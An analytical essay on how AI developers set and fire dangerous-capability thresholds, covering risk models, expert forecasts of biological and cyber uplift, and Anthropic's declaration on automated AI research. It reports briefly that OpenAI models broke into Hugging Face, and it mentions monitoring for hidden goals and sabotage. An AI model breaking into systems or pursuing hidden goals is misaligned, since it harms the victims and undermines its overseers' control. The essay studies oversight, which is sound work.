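Precursor tests can show that a dangerous ability is approaching, but not what level of it is too dangerous. A regulator or company can set that level by first stating how much risk it will accept, called a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which lists the steps from an AI model's ability to a catastrophe and the probability of each, and works back to the level of ability at which the risk passes the threshold. Most of the probabilities have to come from experts, because nobody has been able to count the events.

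### Working back from a limit

In a risk model with invented numbers, two people make a serious attempt to build a certain weapon each year, and without AI 1 per cent of such attempts succeed. The police stop half of the successful builders before they act, and one attack in ten becomes a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the government will let AI add at most 0.2 percentage points to that. If a model raises the success rate from 0.01 to s, the added risk is

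2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × (s − 0.01)

which reaches 0.002 when s is 0.03. The capability threshold is therefore a model whose help lets 3 per cent of attempts succeed.

Safeguards raise this threshold. If they keep nine in ten of these people from getting the model's help, the model could raise the success rate to 21 per cent before the added risk reached the limit. A model can also change more than one step. If it also doubles the number of people who try, the threshold without safeguards falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent.

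The threshold's accuracy depends on the other numbers in the chain. If each of the three fixed numbers could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, their product could be off by a factor of almost seven. The threshold could then lie between 1.3 and 14 per cent. It is also hard to test for, because telling a success rate of 3 per cent from one of 1 per cent takes a trial with about 770 people in each group.

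Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They argued that a risk threshold is tied directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, so a company is less likely to guard tightly against one and loosely against another. And a company that sets its risk threshold in advance cannot decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

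They nevertheless advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Their reason, like the Frontier Model Forum's, was that abilities are easier to measure than risk. The estimates should help set the thresholds but not determine them alone.

Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds, rather than to decide releases directly, lets people make the estimates earlier, before a finished model is waiting for release. It does not make them more accurate, and any error in the chain of estimates becomes an error in the threshold. Companies would still have a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step in the chain to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one person to skew the total.

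### How much risk to accept

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. They also report that limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range, across various industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from one another, and an AI regulator could do the same. But in the invented chain, even the most lenient of these limits would let a model raise the success rate only from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent. No trial could detect so small a rise, so any measurable help would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own weighing of harms and benefits, since its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. That weighing requires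 a judgement about values, as the cost-ratio rule for alarms did.

OpenAI has a partial risk threshold. It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had not explicitly linked this definition to its capability thresholds.

### Forecasts of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked experts how a given AI ability would change the final risk, without estimating the individual steps. The study, by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again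 assuming AI had reached certain abilities. A memo from the institute gives the median expert's estimates.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

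The measures in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They combine protections against people who try to get around a model's refusals with a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. An AI company controls only the model protections, so it cannot credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

In the second and third rows, the median risk is slightly lower for an AI that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus than for one that passes a written test, even though the first AI has shown far more ability. The gap is small and may be noise, but the estimate for the first AI should be much higher. The respondents seem to have been expressing a general sense of "much more dangerous" rather than adjusting their estimates to each level of ability, so a threshold based on their answers would be just as vague.

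The median respondent in an expert survey did not expect AI to match virologists on a test until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to teams of virologists and to current models, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, at least about five years earlier than forecast. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards around the forecast would have been unprepared.

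An if-then estimate describes what it would mean for a model to pass a test. An expert may get this right even if they are wrong about when the model will pass. Such estimates are therefore better suited to setting the level of a trigger than to predicting when it will fire.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), by a co-author of that study, estimates every step in the chain for lone attackers: how many people there are of each educational background, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The paper studies a threshold at which an AI enables a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan.

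Righetti estimated that crossing the threshold would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the second figure. An increase to 1.0 per cent would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti valued at about $100 billion and judged to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, or about 6,000 more deaths a year. At Righetti's value per death, that is $50 billion, half the sum he took as OpenAI's threshold. The reviewers could see Righetti's figures when they gave their own, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it looks.

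### Nine models of cyberattack

There is more data on cybercrime than on bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built for the organisation SaferAI, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step of the attack.

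They first estimated these factors without AI, using crime data, published cases and expert reviewers. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. This links a test score to an amount of harm, which company policies do not do. In principle, someone who set a tolerable loss in dollars could use this link to find the score at which a model would exceed it.

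Filling in the models took a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then revise them. A 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants used several hundred experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes that few people know both AI and the field where the harm would occur.

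For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the scenario that both the model and the human experts assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

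AI as of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the decrease was an artefact of the ranges they gave. The estimates without AI had a long tail of very costly outcomes, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more even ranges that cut off this tail, which lowers the average even if the attacks haven't changed.

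The simulated panel's risk estimates also sometimes fell as the AI's ability rose. A developer cannot use such a curve to convert a risk limit into a single level of ability, because several levels may correspond to the same risk. The human panel's curve rose steadily, but may have done so partly because the experts saw all the tasks side by side. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons.

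Estimates of harm also depend on the baseline chosen. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* translates companies' cyber thresholds into expected yearly harm, starting from an estimate of $500 billion in global losses a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth of that estimate. The paper gives no figure for biological weapons because Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to support one.

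### Scoring forecasters on nearby questions

Nobody can score these experts on the catastrophe itself, because years without one provide as little evidence about forecasters as they do about safeguards. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to give twenty-to-one evidence for an expert who puts the yearly chance at 0.3 per cent over one who puts it at 1.5 per cent. Researchers have therefore scored forecasters on related questions whose answers become known.

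The closest such question was about a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

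| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The percentages represent five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, but chance does not explain the gap between the results and 27 per cent. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Today's models are much stronger than those in the trial, so it is now better evidence of how well experts forecast than of what AI can do.

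Across the two studies, experts overestimated by years how long AI would take to match virologists on a test, and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Both errors are consistent with AI being better at answering questions about a procedure than at helping someone carry it out. If a developer had set its trigger at the virologists' score and cited the 1.5 per cent risk to justify it, the trigger would have fired in April 2025 for an ability that gave novices no measurable help that summer.

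A much larger exercise suggests the same caution about dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions on threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so their low AI forecasts did not simply reflect pessimism about technology. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was no more accurate than extending the existing trend.

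A good record on short-run questions gives little guidance about whose forecasts of rare events to trust. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried had clearly better scores. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a 0.18 per cent chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3 per cent for all respondents. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement among respondents, as the middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

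One reason is that related questions test only some of the steps in a risk forecast. A trial can show whether novices succeed with a model's help, but it gives little evidence of how many people want to cause an epidemic. Forecasters must estimate both, and someone who is good at the first may not be good at the second.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose two minimum tests for estimates of things that nobody can observe. The estimator should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve with relevant evidence. They applied both tests to panels of simulated experts, which estimated an AI agent's score on hacking tasks from the scores of other agents.

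The panels' average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' names, the panels lost most of their skill. One of the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A capability trigger depends on that kind of estimate, because each new model tends to be better than the last. And the panels predicted test scores, which is very different from predicting attacks.

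### Surveys of a company's own staff

Staff at AI companies are best placed to notice the automation of AI research. But METR found that Anthropic's survey of 16 staff provided little evidence for the company's February 2026 judgement that the risk of catastrophe from this automation was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a group of 16 each answer is 6 per cent of the total.

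METR also objected that the argument considered only the full automation of research. AI could greatly speed up research before then, so a company might already be moving dangerously fast even if its staff correctly say that AI cannot replace them.

METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had its own test results and because, since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. On the original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A company could make its next survey more informative by asking staff to predict something measurable, such as how long a set of tasks will take with and without the model, and then timing the tasks.

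Wording also affects the results of larger surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The first date had moved 13 years closer in a single year, and different framings of the same question shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. The position of a threshold based on one survey question may therefore depend heavily on how the question was phrased.

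### Comparing and updating thresholds

Estimates this uncertain can still rank thresholds by risk. Righetti estimated that adding help with discovering new viruses to the abilities described above would raise expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. If he overestimated tenfold how many people would try, both figures would fall tenfold, but the second would still be about three and a half times the first. Somebody who believes neither total could therefore accept that the second threshold needs stronger safeguards. An error that affects only one of the estimates, such as a mistake about virus discovery, would change the ratio.

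Written chains also let people find out why they disagree, which ratings like "high" and "moderate" alone do not. When Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panel differed from human experts on one ransomware estimate, they used the panel's written reasons to trace the difference to an ambiguity in the question. They reworded the question, ran the panel again, and got consistent answers.

Forecasters can then revise one step at a time as new evidence arrives. After learning the result of the laboratory trial, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their answers also moved closer together, but some of this convergence may be imitation, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

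Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk given different results from future trials. If 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the tasks, the median estimate was 0.3 per cent; at 25 per cent it was 0.7 per cent, and at 50 per cent it was 1.3 per cent. These answers allow the earlier calculation, which used an invented chain, to be done with real estimates. If a regulator tolerates a total risk of 0.5 per cent, a straight line between the first two points gives a capability threshold of about 15 per cent success. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per cent would take a trial nearly twice the size of Active Site's.

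The forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models. On those figures, the success rate would not reach the 15 per cent threshold until after 2030. Similar respondents had also expected the virology test result to come after 2030.

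## Thresholds declared crossed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had both fired their own triggers for biological weapons by July 2025, years before the forecasters expect novices to reach that 15 per cent threshold. The firings do not contradict the forecast, because neither company had found that its model could do what its threshold describes, only that it could no longer show that the model could not.

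The table lists the main firings developers declared between spring 2025 and November 2026. The sources are release documents, press reports and, for the last firing, a share prospectus. The table leaves out later models that stayed under safeguards already in place. The two Google entries are alerts, which Google sets below its critical levels.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | What the developer concluded | What followed |
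|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert for help with cyberattacks | Past the alert, below the critical level | Faster work on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Classifiers and tighter security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" for biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, so a precaution | Monitoring of conversations |
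| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | At the alert | Extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" for cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Fuller access for vetted security specialists |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | "Critical" for cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Slower release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated AI research | Met, on expectation | Further assessment |

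Astra comes closest to a clear crossing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical abilities. OpenAI has described Astra as the first model to meet that threshold.

### Firing on doubt

When Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the chemical and biological threshold. Unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. OpenAI gave much the same reason for ChatGPT agent two months later, and again for the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

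In practice, both companies had changed their rule. The written trigger fires when a model has a dangerous ability, but the one they used fires when the developer cannot show that the model lacks it. This second trigger fires earlier, though better tests can delay it by letting a developer clear its models for longer. Once the tests saturate, the developer cannot clear any new model, so the trigger fires for every one.

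Active Site's laboratory trial offers a rare check on these decisions because it used models from the same months. AI gave its novices no measurable help, which suggests that the two companies declared their thresholds crossed early, although the trial was too small to rule out AI doubling the success rate. Firing early is not a reason to raise the threshold, because a trigger should fire while the danger is still unlikely if missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

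Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company therefore took much of the required action without declaring the threshold crossed, so a count of declared crossings would miss cases like this.

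### What counts as doubling

The threshold for automated AI research has the most exact definition of those in the table. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, it is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

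For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that overall capabilities are improving at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the pace it would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

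Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make training 9 times as effective. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is 81-fold progress in a year.

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers' output has to more than triple, because they also need computers for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Tripling the pace on the same computers then takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part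 in its review of Anthropic, estimates the speed-up researchers need at four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

By the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by 41 per cent and overall progress by about 21 per cent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. On the second reading, the trigger would have fired at an overall pace of about 1.2 times the baseline. Anthropic settled on the first reading in April.

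### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

METR (2026) recommended in May that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August, which covered models up to 15 July, referred to such indicators. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic put the acceleration they showed at "less than a factor of 2". The company thought that causes other than AI had probably produced the 2025 speed-up, but that AI had become a key factor in sustaining it.

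The unpublished version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure had exceeded two.

METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's own example, that pace gives 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a pace of 2, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart. "Less than 2" was true of the estimate but misled readers, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed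 that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it revised its account of the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
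|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

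The entry for 9 November comes from the model's system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and risks. It concerns one model, while the declaration a day later concerns the company's research as a whole, so both can be true. Zinner found no separate announcement of the declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors may have been the first to hear of it because a company can be sued for leaving a material risk out of a prospectus.

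Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Anthropic was therefore judging whether it had crossed its own trigger while preparing a sale worth about $60 billion. The sale could have biased that judgement in either direction, since rapid progress attracts investors and an admitted danger may put them off.

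Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Its policy lists several plans for that point:

- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers;
- complete logs of all critical AI development work, which AI models search for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other models;
- systematic tests for hidden goals in its models;
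- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes together.

Anthropic had started the security projects by April, seven months before the trigger fired. The list does not include a pause. The six-week training delay and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced later in November were separate, voluntary steps.

### How good was the evidence for a doubling?

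Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

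Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, both report that the estimate depends heavily on how analysts handle the scores.

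| Analysis of the index | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Rochet and Rice had the same problem with their curves for fish stocks. Here the threshold of two lies in the middle of the disputed range, so a developer that wanted to stay below it could have chosen a reasonable method that gave that result.

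The choice of baseline is another weak point, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 that makes the later pace look faster. To avoid this, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was 20 per cent above the average for March 2024 to October 2025, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Including unreleased models, by contrast, raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, while adding the internal models makes the faster pace look lasting. People who could see only released models could not have known this at the time.

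METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, and the evidence easily meets that standard.

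Cotra read the published report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This does not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing, because they were judging July and Cotra was judging October. Cotra's conclusion assumes that a doubling on well-specified tasks represents a doubling in overall capabilities, and that METR's baseline is close to the fastest earlier pace. Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but the figure comes from informal polls in a chat channel and METR gave it little weight.

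### Firing on a forecast

Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expectations, so it did not have to settle these arguments first. It relied on expectations because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmarks measure finished models, so they reflect research from months before.

In a hypothetical example, research at a company doubles its pace today. The first model to benefit is ready in four months, and analysts want to see three such models, two months apart, before they trust the trend. They confirm the doubling in month eight, when the company has made 16 months of progress at the old pace. Going by the policy's example, its training has become about 19 times as effective, compared with four times at the old pace. A trigger that waits for benchmarks adds those eight months to the delay the safety buffer must cover.

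Forecasts avoid the wait but can be wrong, and outsiders cannot examine the ones Anthropic used. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not state in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

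Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is reasonable for research methods, because spreading them would hasten the danger the threshold addresses, but it is less convincing for the forecast. A statement such as "we expect 2.3 times the baseline pace by next summer" would give a rival very little to copy.

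A recorded forecast from Anthropic would be valuable because this trigger, unlike those for weapons, can be checked afterwards. The planned safeguards are mostly security, logging and testing, which do not slow the research much, so the company will be able to see whether the doubling arrives. If it does not, the firing was a false alarm. The voluntary six-week delay would hardly affect this check, since the AI Futures Project estimated that its effect would be small. Without a recorded forecast, Anthropic could describe almost any later pace as what it had expected.

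Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes some way towards a public record by proposing regular figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Meanwhile, benchmarks are becoming less useful for this purpose. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

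### Revising the rules

Most revisions of Anthropic's policy have followed difficulty in applying it. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so testers would not have to rush. Under the buffer formula for the simulated trigger, adding three months between tests requires a buffer 0.75 doublings larger if ability doubles every four months, or 1.5 doublings larger if it doubles every two months. The longer interval was an improvement only if the extra time let testers draw out at least that much more of a model's ability.

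On 14 May 2025, about a week before first applying its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed their security requirements. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic changed its policy much further in February 2026. It had found its preset levels ambiguous, and now wrote that it could not specify in advance which tests would be decisive. The new policy replaced safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low, though Anthropic conceded that developers may differ a lot on what counts as a good argument. It also cited competition as a reason for the change, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

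Critics regarded the rewrite as a loosening, and the text supports them on the main point. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new policy makes that standard a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed the threshold for automating entry-level research, two weeks after writing that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. A new threshold for AI systems with the opportunity to commit sabotage serves much of the same purpose, and Anthropic noted that it might make sense to add earlier research thresholds again.

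The new policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and that outside experts review some of these reports. METR had an estimate to correct only because of the August report and its private version.

A revision can also tighten one part of a threshold and relax another. The February version of the threshold for novel weapons covered models that significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in making a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold includes smaller disasters but probably requires a more capable model.

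### Keeping the old rule running

A company can make a series of sensible revisions and end up with a policy it would have rejected if proposed all at once. One suggested check is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which people work out what a careful developer would have promised several years ago and hold today's models to that promise.

The weakness of this idea is hindsight, since a critic can always imagine that a careful developer would have promised more. Some tripwires set years ago would also have been bad. Many people in 2020 might have set one at a model that passes advanced biology exams, but developers have since learned that passing written tests shows little about whether a model can help someone in a laboratory.

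Published policies solve the first problem because they record what the developer promised. Under Anthropic's March 2025 rule, the question for November 2026 would be whether its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The company could barely rule this out in February, and METR's interviews since then describe early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. Under the February 2026 rule, the question would be whether AI could produce two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. If progress in those years was slower than the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic now uses as its baseline, the February 2026 trigger would have fired before the current one did.

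Bristol Bay's salmon managers work out every summer when the old rule would have opened the fishery. An AI developer could do the same with little effort by reporting, for a year or two after each revision of a trigger, whether the previous version would have fired. If only the old version would have fired, the company would have to explain the difference while the decision was still open. The difference would not prove the new version wrong, because the old one may have been badly designed.

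### Delay, procedure and harm

These firings have produced usable figures for delay. If Anthropic had crossed the research threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it. At 81-fold progress a year, training would have become about four times as effective in that time. That would have used up four-fifths, on a log scale, of the sixfold margin in the company's first policy before any new safeguard began. The assessment went from "less than a factor of 2" to "met" in 88 days, so a company that reports every three to six months can pass a threshold between two reports.

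They have also exposed procedural faults that the companies can correct. The ASL-3 firing required classifiers from May 2025, the same month Anthropic's eleven-month gap on contractors' traffic began. Checking in the first week that every safeguard was running on every platform would have found it. In the research case, the public learned of the declaration through a revised paragraph in a prospectus, so a policy could usefully specify who announces a firing, where, and within how many days.

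There is almost no evidence on whether the thresholds are set at the right level of danger. No danger has yet arrived after a trigger fired in time, so the miss rate could still be as high as 100 per cent.

The nearest thing to evidence about harm comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI began treating its models as "High" in February 2026, and its models broke into Hugging Face in July, so they did have the ability that the threshold describes. Customer vetting was one of the measures that followed the February firing, but it could not have prevented the breach because most of the activity came from an unreleased model.
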